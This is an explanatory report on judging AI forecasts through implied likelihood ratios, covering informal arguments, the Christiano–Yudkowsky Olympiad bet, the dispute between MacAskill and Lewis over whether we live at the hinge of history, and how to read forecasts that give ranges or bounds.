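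Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018) reply in *Justify your alpha* that these figures apply only to tests that allow for both directions and compare the result with an effect of exactly zero. A researcher who had predicted the direction could claim a factor of up to 6.8 for the same result (own arithmetic). Benjamin and colleagues agree that there is no unique conversion, and add that selective reporting makes published results less credible. A single significant result therefore supports a factor of about 3, or perhaps 7 if the direction was clearly predicted, which is much less than 20. The philosopher William MacAskill used both Jeffreys's scale and this estimate in the dispute over the most influential time in history.

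### A ceiling on informal arguments

Much of the evidence in AI forecasts consists of arguments, which have no p-values. But a reader can still put an upper limit on how much an argument is worth. What the reader has observed is that the argument looks convincing, so the ratio is:

P(looks convincing | H) / P(looks convincing | not-H)

The probability that an argument of this kind would look convincing when its conclusion is true cannot be more than 1. If it would look convincing 10% of the time when its conclusion is false, the ratio is at most 1/0.1, or 10. If the first probability is 60%, the ratio is 6. Even a ratio of 10 raises a prior of 1% to only about 9%.

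Scott Alexander's essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* describes a case where the ratio falls to 1. When he was young, Alexander read *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory by Immanuel Velikovsky, and found it obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct too, until he read the replies to them and was convinced again. He stopped changing his mind after reading other fringe historians, who were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky but contradicted each other. At least some of the arguments that had convinced him were therefore wrong. He decided that false arguments about ancient history sounded as convincing to him as true ones, so he should ignore the arguments and keep his prior. He still trusts his own reasoning on most other subjects.

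Readers of AI forecasts could test themselves in a similar way by counting how often they have found arguments both for and against the same conclusion convincing. In each case, one of the arguments must have led to a false conclusion. Readers who regularly find both sides convincing should assume an error rate much higher than 10%.

Collecting more arguments may not raise the ceiling. Two independent arguments, each with a ceiling of 10, could together be worth up to 100. But suppose a reader has a one in ten chance of being unable to tell good arguments about AI from bad ones, in which case any competent argument will convince them. Otherwise they see through every false argument. There is then a 10% chance that twenty false arguments would all convince this reader, so the ceiling for all twenty together is still 10 (own figures).

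Selecting which argument to publish can lower the maximum likelihood ratio that argument provides. Suppose an author thinks of five independent arguments for a false conclusion, each with a 10% chance of looking convincing, and publishes only the most convincing one. The chance that at least one looks convincing is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, so the published argument can provide a likelihood ratio of at most 2.4 to 1 (own figures).

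This limit applies to the impression an argument makes. Checking one of the argument's premises against data, or seeing one of its predictions come true, provides further evidence with its own ratio.

### Why ordinary evidence can be much stronger

Mark Xu argues in *Strong evidence is common* that people meet very strong evidence all the time. When he tells someone his name, they would probably accept a bet at 20 to 1 that his driver's licence says "Mark Xu". Before he spoke, the odds that this was his name were, generously, one to a million. Dividing the later odds by the earlier odds gives an implied ratio of 20 million, or about 24 bits. If hearing a name can provide that much evidence, it is unclear why an argument about AI should be limited to a ratio of 10 to 1.

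To estimate the strength of the evidence directly, suppose that 1 person in 21 gives a false name, and that false names are as varied as real ones (own figures). Someone with another name would then say "Mark Xu" with probability 1/21 × 1/1,000,000, or 1 in 21 million. A real Mark Xu would say it 20 times out of 21. Dividing the second probability by the first gives 20 million, the same as the implied ratio. If the name were a thousand times rarer, the ratio would be a thousand times larger, but the final odds would still be 20 to 1, because they depend only on how often people give false names. About 20 of the 24 bits just offset the rarity of the name.

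Marcello Herreshoff made a similar point in a discussion of Xu's post. If one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfect forged licence, nobody can use licences to become more than 99.9% sure of anyone's name. He suggested that very large ratios are more common when evidence makes an improbable hypothesis worth considering than when it makes a plausible one nearly certain. AI forecasts usually start with a claim that people are already considering. Someone lying about their name is very unlikely to choose "Mark Xu" from a million possible names, whereas an author who is wrong about AI catastrophe can only overestimate or underestimate its probability.

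Evidence is also weaker when its source has a motive to mislead. Someone replying to Xu pointed out that a stranger who gave his name as Lee Kuan Yew, the name of Singapore's first prime minister, would arouse suspicion. The name may be no rarer than Xu's, but people have more reason to give it falsely, as a joke or to impress. For the same reason, a company's announcement of its own breakthrough is weaker evidence than the same announcement from someone with nothing to gain.

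Xu also wrote that a trader needs evidence of only 200 to 1 to be 50% sure of being in the top 1%, and that this might be easy to get. Someone suggested that a year of excellent returns would be enough. Satvik Beri, who works in data science, answered that market conditions can stay the same for a long time, so a strategy that did well for a year may well do no better than average in the next. The trading days have a shared cause, like the three benchmark results. Xu replied that he had not said what size or length of returns would be enough. Beri thought people become overconfident by adding up many small pieces of evidence and neglecting the correlations, and underconfident by rounding strong evidence down to more reasonable-looking odds.

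Evidence of a trillion to one should make a reader look for a mistake. A reviewer of Xu's post first took the post as support for ignoring an argument this strong when everyday observation seemed to contradict it, but withdrew this reasoning three and a half years later. If two pieces of evidence, each worth a trillion to one, point in opposite directions, at least one is almost certainly wrong or misunderstood, so a reader should not simply cancel them out and return to the prior. The ceiling also applies here. If there is a 1% chance that someone would have produced the same argument by mistake when its conclusion was false, the argument is worth at most 100 to 1.

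### The Olympiad forecasts

Readers usually have to estimate likelihoods after they know what happened, but Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky published theirs beforehand. They forecast whether an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a very difficult six-problem competition for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano recorded the forecasts in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance of gold at 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16% after inviting him to go higher.

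| Outcome | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Ratio | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold by 2025 | 16% | 8% | 2 | 1 bit for Yudkowsky |
| No gold by 2025 | 84% | 92% | 0.91 | about 1/8 bit for Christiano |

The credit is unequal because both men thought gold was unlikely, Christiano more so. Christiano would have needed about eight questions like this one to resolve in his favour to gain as much credit as Yudkowsky could from a single gold (own arithmetic). If Yudkowsky had raised his forecast to 30%, gold would have favoured him by a factor of 3.75.

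In July 2025 an AI system from Google DeepMind solved five of the six Olympiad problems and scored 35 points out of 42 (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). It worked within the normal time limit of 4.5 hours, and the Olympiad's coordinators graded its answers. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model. Christiano confirmed that the question had resolved in favour of gold. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems had reached only the silver standard, after two to three days of computation. Christiano had said in advance that a silver medal would earn Yudkowsky nothing.

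The result was one bit of evidence, or a factor of 2, that Yudkowsky was the better forecaster of this question. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now put 67% on Yudkowsky. The factor of 2 does not apply to his other views, such as that advanced AI would kill everyone, because neither man had said how probable gold would be if those views were true or false.

Christiano did say in his post how gold would change his views on two other claims. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, might rise from 30% to 50%. The implied ratios are 2 and 2.3 (own arithmetic).

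These figures also show what Christiano must have thought about the likelihoods. If transformative AI by 2040 has a probability of 40% given gold, then 3.2 points of his 8% for gold belong to futures where it arrives by then, and 4.8 points to futures where it does not. Dividing 3.2% by 25% and 4.8% by 75% gives:

P(gold by 2025 | transformative AI by 2040) = 12.8%

P(gold by 2025 | no transformative AI by 2040) = 6.4%

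So he thought gold by 2025 was unlikely even if transformative AI was coming by 2040, but twice as likely as if it wasn't. By the same arithmetic, four years without gold should have lowered his 25% to about 23.7%. These ratios cover the whole period from early 2022. The silver result of 2024 had already made gold look more likely, so applying the full factor of 2 to a forecast made in June 2025 would count some of the evidence twice.

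Christiano first suggested that anyone who gave his and Yudkowsky's views equal weight should give Yudkowsky's twice as much if Yudkowsky won the bet. A commenter thought a factor of about 1.05 was more reasonable, because neither man had spent much time on the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the suggestion to a footnote. He said that the bet compared a few hours' thought by each man, whereas people want to know whose model of AI is right, and that the result was not independent of other evidence about them. He also thought the question had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had invested in automated theorem proving.

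Christiano also gave a chance of under 4% that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which his rule normally took to be problem 6. According to Willison's (2025) blog entry on the Gemini result, the Google and OpenAI systems both solved problems 1 to 5 and failed problem 6. Yudkowsky had given no probability for this question, so the failure gives no likelihood ratio between the two forecasters.

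### Explaining a gap

In the benchmark example, the implied ratio was 27 and the cited ratio was 5, which leaves a factor of 5.4 unexplained. Like the forecaster who moved from 0.2% to 80%, this forecaster may have used evidence they didn't cite, stated a prior they never believed, or given the evidence too much weight. The forecaster may also have counted dependent results as independent, or the reader's estimates may be wrong.

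A reader who can question the forecaster should first ask what the forecast would be if all three benchmark results turned out to be errors. Removing evidence worth 5 to 1 from a forecast of 75% leaves 38%. A forecaster who answers 38% has another reason for being above 10%, while one who answers 10% was relying on the three results for the whole change.

| Explanation | Forecast without the three results | Second question | Likely answer |
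|---|---|---|---|
| Uncited evidence | about 38% | Why is it above 10%? | Names other evidence |
| Prior never held | about 38% | Why is it above 10%? | Has always thought it was about 38% |
| Dependence ignored | about 10% | How probable was the second result, given the first? | Still 60% and 20% |
| Too much weight | about 10% | How probable was the second result, given the first? | 85% and 55%, but the forecast is still 75% |
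| Reader's estimate wrong | about 10% | How probable was each result if the claim is false? | A much lower figure, with reasons |

People may not know what they would have believed without a piece of evidence, so their answers need checking against other records. A forecast near 38% from before the benchmark results came out suggests that 10% was never the forecaster's real starting point. Likewise, a forecaster who takes 10% from a base rate for new technologies, but never starts that low for any other technology, probably does not believe the base rate.

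Overweighting the evidence is the hardest explanation to establish, because it requires agreement on every likelihood. The best check is for the forecaster to write down, before the next result, the probability of that result under each hypothesis and the forecast that would follow, as Christiano did. If the forecast then moves much further than those figures imply, neither an old prior nor uncited evidence can explain the difference, unless other news arrived at the same time. Psychologists have measured the same kind of error in experiments where the correct ratio is known.

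The implied ratio can also be smaller than the cited evidence supports. Suppose the forecaster agrees that the evidence is worth 27 to 1 but moves only from 10% to 20%, which implies a ratio of 2.25 (own figures). They may know of unmentioned evidence against the claim, worth 12 to 1. They may doubt the benchmarks, in which case they do not really accept the 27. Or they may have rounded strong evidence down to a more comfortable answer, as Beri described. Asking what the forecast would be without the three results also helps here. If the answer is under 2%, the forecaster has a reason for doubt that the stated prior of 10% leaves out.

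## A full published case: whether we live at the most influential time

The fullest published dispute over an implied likelihood ratio is about whether people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) calculated that anyone who finds this even 10% likely needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 million, and he doubted that such evidence exists. Gregory Lewis, a frequent forecaster, replied that MacAskill's own estimate required a ratio of 100,000.

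### The claim and its connection to AI

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that we live during "the hinge of history", and that humanity will survive its most dangerous period if it acts wisely over the next few centuries. MacAskill wanted a version of this claim that could help donors decide whether to spend now or invest. At a real return of 5% a year, an investment grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Donors who care about the distant future therefore need a good reason to spend today, such as opportunities better than any that will come later.

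He measures a person's influence by how much good they could expect to do by spending a fixed amount of resources directly instead of investing it. This requires knowledge as well as opportunity, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, would not count as influential. He tests the claim that we are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. He suggests that "among the very most influential" could mean being one of the top million.

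Some forecasts about AI imply the hinge claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom describe an AI that keeps improving its own intelligence until it is more capable than all of humanity and can use the resources of the universe as it likes. Everything that follows will be shaped by the values people gave it or, if they failed to do so, by its own goals. MacAskill calls this value lock-in. If it happens in our lifetimes and we can affect the result, nobody born later will have comparable influence. Someone who gives a 20% chance to all of this happening and a vast population following must give the hinge claim at least a 20% chance.

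MacAskill also applies the implication in reverse, arguing that readers who can't believe we are among the most influential people ever must reject Bostrom and Yudkowsky's account. He discusses a second argument for the hinge claim, that the danger of extinction is unusually high now and will fall once humanity becomes wiser or settles other planets.

### A prior from random sampling

MacAskill bases his prior on what Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption. Under this assumption, before considering any facts about their own position, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from everyone who ever lives. In a population of n people, the prior probability of being among the m who have the most of some quality is m/n. Scotland has 5.4 million people, so someone there has a prior of 1 in 54,000 of being one of its 100 funniest.

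The prior for the hinge claim depends on how many people are still to come. The Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years, which at a billion people per century gives 10,000 trillion people. If humanity also settled 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, with as many people at each, the total would be about a trillion trillion. MacAskill uses only a hundred trillion in his main calculation, which is a large concession to those who believe the hinge claim. The second row's prior and the whole last column are this report's own calculations.

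| People still to come | Prior of being in the top million | Ratio needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A hundred trillion (10¹⁴) | 1 in 100 million | 11 million |
| 10,000 trillion (10¹⁶) | 1 in 10 billion | 1.1 billion |
| A trillion trillion (10²⁴) | 1 in a million trillion | about 10¹⁷ |

### A factor of 10 million

MacAskill divides the probabilities, 1 in 10 by 1 in 100 million, and gets 10 million. Dividing the odds gives 11 million, or about 23 bits. He compares his 10 million with a clinical trial that has a p-value of 0.05, which he takes to give a factor of about 3, and with the factor of 100 that Jeffreys called decisive. The case for the hinge claim consists of informal arguments. When he wrote, they generally did not rest on data, extrapolated trends or well-understood mechanisms, and few outside critics had examined them closely. He does not see why they should count for more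 than a good trial, let alone three million times as much.

A footnote in MacAskill's 2020 working paper defines the Bayes factor incorrectly, and the version published as a book chapter in 2022 repeats the mistake. The footnote gives:

P(hypothesis | evidence) / P(not-hypothesis | evidence)

This definition gives the posterior odds, so anyone who ends at 10% has a Bayes factor of 1/9, whatever their prior was. The error doesn't affect MacAskill's figures, because he gets 10 million by comparing the posterior with the prior, and takes 3 and 100 from authors who use the correct definition.

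The comparison with a trial is weaker than it looks, because a p-value of 0.05 is only just significant, so a factor of 3 is close to the least that a successful trial can provide. Large factors are also common, as Xu's example of a stranger giving his name showed. MacAskill makes the same point with a shuffled pack of cards. Any particular order has a prior of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, but looking at the cards is enough to establish it. Good enough evidence can therefore overcome a tiny prior, so MacAskill needs a reason to think that evidence for the hinge claim is unlike looking at the cards.

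### Fishiness

Suppose the cards come out in perfect order, with each suit running from two to ace. A shuffled pack is as likely to produce this order as any other, but most people would suspect that nobody had shuffled it, because that is plausible and would make perfect order likely. A random-looking order has no such explanation. MacAskill calls a claim "fishy" when there is a plausible alternative of this kind.

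For the hinge claim, the alternative is that we have reasoned badly. People notice the importance of events around them more easily than the importance of events in other periods. Those who want more action against extinction risk, among whom MacAskill includes himself, also have a motive to overstate the case. His example of the first bias is Li Si, a philosopher of China's Qin dynasty, who urged his ruler to unify the world because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". In symbols, MacAskill's argument is that the first of these products is much larger than the second:

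P(reasoning badly) × P(seems like the hinge | reasoning badly)

P(reasoning well) × P(seems like the hinge | reasoning well)

In a 2019 draft, he had supposed that in just one of the last hundred centuries, people would have had convincing evidence that they were at the hinge when they were not. He thought this was conservative, given the rise of Christianity, the Reformation and the two world wars. The false-alarm rate is then 1%, so even evidence that was certain to appear at the real hinge would have a likelihood ratio of at most 100. It would raise a prior of 1 in 100 million to only about 1 in a million.

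This is the ceiling on informal arguments applied to history, and it is the best part of MacAskill's case. But it should be counted only once. Fishiness is a reason to raise the probability of the evidence if the claim is false, which lowers the ratio. A reader who has already limited the ratio to 100 for this reason can't also discount the result for fishiness.

### Lewis applies the method to MacAskill

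Lewis asked MacAskill what his own posterior was. Lewis would have guessed from the paper that it was about 1 in a million at most, given a prior of 1 in 100 million and less than decisive evidence. But in 2019 MacAskill had put his probability between 0.1% and 1%, though he called the range made-up and very unstable. He confirmed in his reply to Lewis that his view was nearer 0.1% than 1 in a million. The table shows this report's calculation of the strength of evidence each posterior implies.

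| Posterior | Ratio implied by a prior of 1 in 100 million | Bits | Further ratio needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 100 | 6.6 | 111,000 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 16.6 | 111 |
| 1% | 1 million | 19.9 | 11 |

The odds in the first two rows differ by a factor of 1,000, which Lewis pointed out is also the difference between 1% and 91%. He also split the factor of 100,000 into two parts. If the arguments about particular risks contributed a factor of less than 100, as the paper suggested, MacAskill's other reasons had to contribute more than 1,000. Those reasons were informal too, and the paper listed caveats to them. If such reasons could take him more than halfway from the prior to a significant probability, why couldn't arguments about a specific danger such as AI take someone the rest of the way?

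This reply succeeds against the paper's central comparison. To reach 10%, a person at 0.1% needs a further factor of 111 and a person at 1% needs a factor of 11, both far below 10 million.

The paper's priors ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million trillion, a spread of ten orders of magnitude, while MacAskill's posterior spanned only one order of magnitude. Lewis also thought it "pretty fishy" to combine an astronomically small prior with a massive update and still be confident of the result. He argued that if a prior makes ordinary beliefs look like one-in-a-million surprises, it should become less credible relative to other priors. The card example supports him, because someone who sees the cards in perfect order gives up the assumption that the pack was shuffled. In MacAskill's argument, the corresponding assumption is that influence is spread at random over everyone who ever lives.

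Lewis also thought the method proved too much, because an estimate of how many people might live in the distant future should not settle questions about the climate. Before any scientist had studied nuclear winter, for example, someone could have used the method to dismiss the danger almost entirely, since a serious danger would have made that generation highly influential.

### Early, on one planet and growing fast

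MacAskill answered that he updated so much because we live very early in what may be a long history, we all live on one planet, and the economy is growing unusually fast. The paper explains that while everyone is on one planet, a single disaster could kill us all, any sum of money is a relatively large share of the world's resources, and people can communicate with almost anyone at once. Fast growth brings new technologies sooner, including any that might decide the future. It also has to be temporary, because an economy that grew by even 2% a year for 10,000 years would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy.

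Both the working paper and the chapter say that the single-planet argument should cause "a major update", but neither says how large. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, a review of the paper, says it is a shame that MacAskill gave no real figures for his own prior and posterior.

Lewis replied that people who believe the hinge claim already know that humanity is young and lives on one planet, and take this for granted when they discuss the danger from AI. MacAskill left those facts out to get a tiny prior, then objected that the arguments about AI could not overcome it. Lewis called this a bait-and-switch. MacAskill thought the charge was not totally fair, because leaving the facts out shows how surprising our position is. He thinks we need to recognize this to see why we might be living in a computer simulation, for example.

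Being early can justify an enormous factor, as some arithmetic shows. *The hinge of history hypothesis* (Mogensen 2022), a reply to MacAskill, uses figures of at least 100 billion people born so far and 7.7 billion alive now. This report's own arithmetic adds the assumptions that a hundred trillion people are still to come and that the million most influential people ever are all alive today.

| What a person knows about their position | Chance of being in the top million |
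|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 100 million |
| They are among the first 100 billion people | 1 in 100,000 |
| They are alive today | 1 in 7,700 |

The first step multiplies the chance by 1,000 and the second by 13, and neither requires an argument about AI. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the top row falls to 1 in a million trillion but the other two rows stay the same. Most of the huge factor offsets the size of the future, as most of the evidence in Xu's example offset the rarity of his name. This partly answers Lewis's complaint about the range of priors. A posterior can be fairly stable even when the prior is uncertain by ten orders of magnitude, if the same uncertainty affects both the prior and the evidence of being early.

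The table assumes that the most influential people are alive today, so its figures need to be multiplied by the probability that this is true. That probability need not be tiny. MacAskill says that someone who thinks it 10% likely that the most influential time has unusually fast growth should give at least a 10% probability to that time falling within a 10,000-year period that includes our own. Spreading that 10% evenly over 100 centuries gives 0.1% for this century (own arithmetic), which is the lower end of his forecast.

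However, that 0.1% is for a century, while the prior of 1 in 100 million is for being one of a million people. MacAskill's range of 0.1% to 1% also began as a forecast about the most influential century. The 2019 draft gave that claim priors of 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, so his forecast implies a ratio between 100 and 10,000 (own arithmetic). Lewis had suggested that confusing the two claims might explain the gap, but MacAskill preferred the explanation about being early and answered 0.1%.

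Facts that everyone alive shares can't justify 0.1% for the claim about people. Even if the whole top million were alive today, a randomly chosen living person would have only a 1 in 7,700 chance, or 0.013%, of being among them. The rest of the support for 0.1% has to come from what is unusual about "us", such as having money to give and knowing about the risks. MacAskill's definition allows for this, since he says a rural farmer in the Central African Republic could not use the opportunities he has in mind. The fairest version of Lewis's figure is therefore at least 100 for the century and about 100,000 for the people. Either figure makes MacAskill's use of 100 as a benchmark awkward.

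The philosopher Toby Ord proposed including the advantage of being early in the prior. An event that settles the future permanently can happen only once, so earlier generations get the first chance at it. MacAskill objected that Ord's prior depends heavily on when one starts counting, and that it would have predicted that the most influential people lived in the past. But he also told Ord he would understand if someone called his three facts part of the prior. And he agreed with Lewis's suggestion to start from an overall judgement and treat the base rate as a reason to lower it, though he had a reservation about what counts as a prior. After those concessions, the factor of 10 million no longer measures how much evidence the arguments about AI have to provide.

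### Karnofsky's most important century

Karnofsky put the chance that this is the most important century, in one sense or another, at 15% to 30%. This roughly follows from his forecast of a two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100. If it arrives, he sees at least a 50% chance that humans soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens, he sees at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them will be able to create a stable galaxy-wide civilization. Using 50% for each step gives a 33% chance that humans stop being the main force and a 17% chance that their replacement can also create such a civilization (own arithmetic).

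His first prior comes from counting centuries. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on the definition of "human". If the future is as long as the past, the chance that any given century is the most important is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If civilization lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

Karnofsky then takes into account how early we are and how far technology has come since civilization began. He finds it reasonable to expect a galaxy-wide civilization to begin within the next 100,000 years, or to give it a 10% chance of beginning within 10,000 years. Either way, each century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important one for its launch. The last two columns are this report's own arithmetic.

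| Starting point | Prior | Ratio for 15% | Ratio for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilization lasts for billions of years | below 1 in 10 million | over 1.8 million | over 4.3 million |
| Future as long as the past, longest estimate | 1 in 100,000 | 18,000 | 43,000 |
| After the background facts | about 1 in 1,000 | 180 | 430 |

He described the remaining gap as roughly 100-fold and accepted that he still bore a burden of proof for his forecasts. He then listed more reasons to think this century is unusual, without putting numbers on them. For example, the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and people have been trying to build AI for less than a century.

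That last fact can make a very large difference. Davidson's prior, which uses it, gives AGI a 20% chance by 2100. Karnofsky's two 50% steps reduce this to 10% for humans losing their central role and 5% for that and a galaxy-wide civilization. Relative to these priors, Karnofsky's forecasts of 30% and 15% imply ratios of only about 4 and 3 (own arithmetic). His forecasts are the same in both calculations, but Davidson's prior already includes facts about AI research that the first prior leaves out.

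Karnofsky also distrusted any reasoning that would lead people in the most important century to conclude that they were not in it. A random-sampling prior would lead them to that conclusion unless their evidence was overwhelming. His objection is not decisive, because a rule can mislead the few people who live in that century and still be right for nearly everyone else. But the rule's rare mistakes would be serious, because they would happen when people had the most influence to waste.

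### When humanity might die out soon

Mogensen mainly objects that MacAskill includes a vast future in the hinge claim. Parfit had in mind a period when humanity's survival is in doubt. As MacAskill words it, anyone who knew the claim was true would also know that humanity will last for a very long time, and so would have no urgent reason to prevent extinction.

Mogensen suggests requiring only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which leaves room for early extinction. But the prior then needs a different calculation. If N is the number of people who now exist or will exist, in millions, a person's chance of being in the top million is 1/N for each possible value of N. The prior is the average of those chances:

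prior = E(1/N), and not 1/E(N)

Here E is the probability-weighted average. The two formulas give very different answers when N might be small. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people alive now are the last. N would then be 7,700, and this possibility alone adds 0.1/7,700, or 1 in 77,000, to the prior. That is thirteen orders of magnitude more than MacAskill's smallest figure and 1,300 times his figure of 1 in 100 million. Reaching 10% from 1 in 77,000 takes a ratio of about 8,600, compared with 11 million from 1 in 100 million (own arithmetic).

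MacAskill had made this mistake in the 2019 draft. He gave civilization a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, or 10 billion centuries. That gives an average of a million centuries, so he set the prior for this century at 1 in a million. William Kiely, whom Mogensen credits with similar points, noticed that if each of the 10 billion centuries gets that prior, the probabilities add up to 10,000 instead of 1. MacAskill accepted that he had used the wrong average. He then restricted the claim to futures with a large population, because those matter to people who care about the distant future. Kiely answered that the present generation may be deciding whether the future is large, and that if it fails, it will have had enormous influence in a world where few people ever live.

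Mogensen and Kiely are right about the hinge as Parfit described it, but their correction helps some AI forecasts more than others. All the added probability comes from futures in which humanity ends soon, where we rank among the most influential simply because there are few people to compare us with. The correction does not make us any more likely to control a vast future. A forecast that AI will lock in values for a galaxy-wide civilization therefore still starts from MacAskill's small prior, until the forecaster takes our early position into account, while a forecast of certain extinction does not. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone, but that people can prevent this and secure a very long future, is making both kinds of claim.

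### How much the evidence about AI has to provide

The growth argument and Karnofsky's count both give a prior of roughly 0.1% for this century, so MacAskill and Karnofsky can start from about the same prior once both allow for our early position. MacAskill finishes at 0.1% to 1%, which means all his other evidence multiplies the odds by 1 to 10. Karnofsky's multiplies them by 180 to 430 (own arithmetic). Much of their disagreement is therefore about the evidence on AI, although the factor of 10 million made this hard to see.

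MacAskill offers one argument that he says holds whatever the prior. People's influence has grown over time as they have learned more, so later generations should have more of it than we do. A well-educated European in 1600, for example, believed that witches could summon storms, and would have done better to pass any money on to us. But if AI locks in the future this century, influence should rise until that moment and then collapse, and otherwise it should keep rising. We would see the same past in either case, so the trend is weak evidence about lock-in, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

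Fishiness is a more serious problem for Karnofsky. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the arguments can raise a prior of 0.1% to at most about 9%. Justifying 15% would require a rate below about 0.6%, and justifying 30% would require one below about 0.2% (own arithmetic). Li Si and the early Christians are poor guides to this rate, because they lived when economies barely grew and nobody was trying to build a thinking machine. The relevant rate is how often people would find equally convincing evidence in a century that has our growth and our early position but turns out not to be decisive. Only the last two centuries come close, and two are far too few to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.2%.

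## When the prior is a range, a bound or a guess

The ratios of 1.3, 6.7 and 8 for Karnofsky's forecasts all use Davidson's central estimates as priors. Davidson also gave low and high estimates, because he thought people could reasonably choose other inputs for his model. Switching from the low estimate to the high one changes each ratio by a factor of 10 or more.

### Davidson's low and high estimates

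The table's ranges come from Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy and, for 2060, from Karnofsky, who quotes them. Karnofsky's "more than 10%" by 2036 is treated as exactly 10%. The ratios are this report's own calculations.

| Deadline | Davidson's range | Karnofsky's forecast | Ratio from the high prior | Ratio from the central prior | Ratio from the low prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 1% to 18% | 10% | 0.5 | 1.3 | 11 |
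| 2060 | 3% to 25% | 50% | 3 | 6.7 | 32 |
| 2100 | 5% to 35% | two-thirds | 3.7 | 8 | 38 |

For 2036, the range doesn't settle whether the evidence was for or against AGI by that date. Someone who ends at 10% must have seen evidence against it, worth about 2 to 1, if they started at 18%, but evidence for it, worth 11 to 1, if they started at 1%. For the two later deadlines, every prior in the range implies evidence of at least 3 to 1 in favour.

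A reader should take all three ratios from the same column, because anyone who accepts the inputs behind the 1% also has to accept the 5% for 2100. The ratio of 19 from the earlier comparison of arrival between 2036 and 2060 with arrival after 2100 or never becomes about 57 with the low estimates and 11 with the high ones (own arithmetic, assuming the 2060 figures come from the same inputs). Karnofsky's view that he faced no enormous burden of proof is easy to accept at the high end, but at the low end he needs stronger evidence than an informal argument can provide if that argument would look convincing one time in ten when false.

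The assumed chance of success in the first year of research accounts for more of the spread than any other input. Davidson uses 1 in 1,000 for his low estimate and 1 in 100 for his high estimate. In the high estimate, he also gives 80% weight to the idea that serious work on AGI began only in 2000. He gives 40% weight to defining a trial by researchers' time, 40% to defining it by computing power, and 10% to defining it by calendar years. In the low estimate, he ignores computing power and assumes a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. Davidson says he set the weights by intuition.

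*Synthetic Priors* (2026) describes I. J. Good's 1950 method for making such numbers easier to judge. A person treats the prior as the result of an imaginary past experiment and asks how many observations it would have taken. In Davidson's model, a first-year chance of AGI of 1 in 100 is like having already watched 100 years of research with one success, and 1 in 1,000 is like having watched 1,000 years with one success. The 64 real years without AGI up to 2020 lower the first estimate to 1 in 164 but the second only to 1 in 1,064. The gap between the estimates shrinks only from a factor of 10 to a factor of 6.5 (own arithmetic), so the choice of imaginary record affects the result more than the real record does.

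### Forecasts that give only a bound

Forecasters often say "less than 1%" or "more than 10%". The implied ratio rises with the posterior and falls as the prior rises, so what a reader can conclude about it depends on whether each forecast is an upper or a lower bound.

| Prior | Posterior | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|
| less than 1% | 10% | more than 11 |
| 1% | more than 10% | more than 11 |
| less than 1% | more than 10% | more than 11 |
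| more than 1% | 10% | less than 11 |
| 1% | less than 10% | less than 11 |
| more than 1% | less than 10% | less than 11 |
| less than 1% | less than 10% | any value |
| more than 1% | more than 10% | any value |

Upper bounds on both forecasts give no information about the ratio. A person who goes from 0.5% to 0.1% fits the seventh row with a ratio of 0.2, and so does one who goes from 0.001% to 9%, with a ratio of almost 10,000.

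Karnofsky's forecast is "more than 10%", so all three of his ratios for 2036 are minimums. If he had 15% in mind, they would be 0.8, 2 and 17.

An upper bound on the posterior gives only an upper bound on the ratio, which can be too high to be useful. Buck Shlegeris's *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history* (2020) works out what MacAskill's 2019 draft implied about human extinction. If civilization has the draft's 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years and every century is equally dangerous, the chance of extinction in any one century can be only about 0.00000009%. MacAskill had put existential risk over the next century, which Shlegeris treats as much the same thing, at less than 1%. With that prior, his forecast implies a ratio of at most 11 million (own arithmetic). But someone who had seen no evidence would also put the risk at less than 1%. Shlegeris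 guessed that MacAskill's real figure was about 0.1%, which would imply a ratio of 1.1 million. MacAskill later changed the argument so that it no longer had this consequence.

### Rounding near 0% and 100%

Rounding a forecast to the nearest whole per cent matters little near 50% but a lot near 0% or 100%. A forecast of 50% could stand for anything from 49.5% to 50.5%, and the odds at those two points differ by only 4%. A forecast of 99% could stand for anything from 98.5% to 99.5%, where the odds run from 66 to 199, a factor of 3. The same factor applies to a forecast of 1%. In the earlier example of a forecaster who goes from 80% to 99%, the implied ratio of about 25 could therefore be anything from 16 to 50 (own arithmetic).

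A prior of "0%" is worse, because it could stand for one in a thousand or one in a billion, so the ratio has a minimum but no maximum. *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* notes that if the prior is exactly zero, the posterior must also be zero, whatever the evidence. Anyone who reports going from 0% to 5% has therefore either rounded the first number or departed from Bayes' rule.

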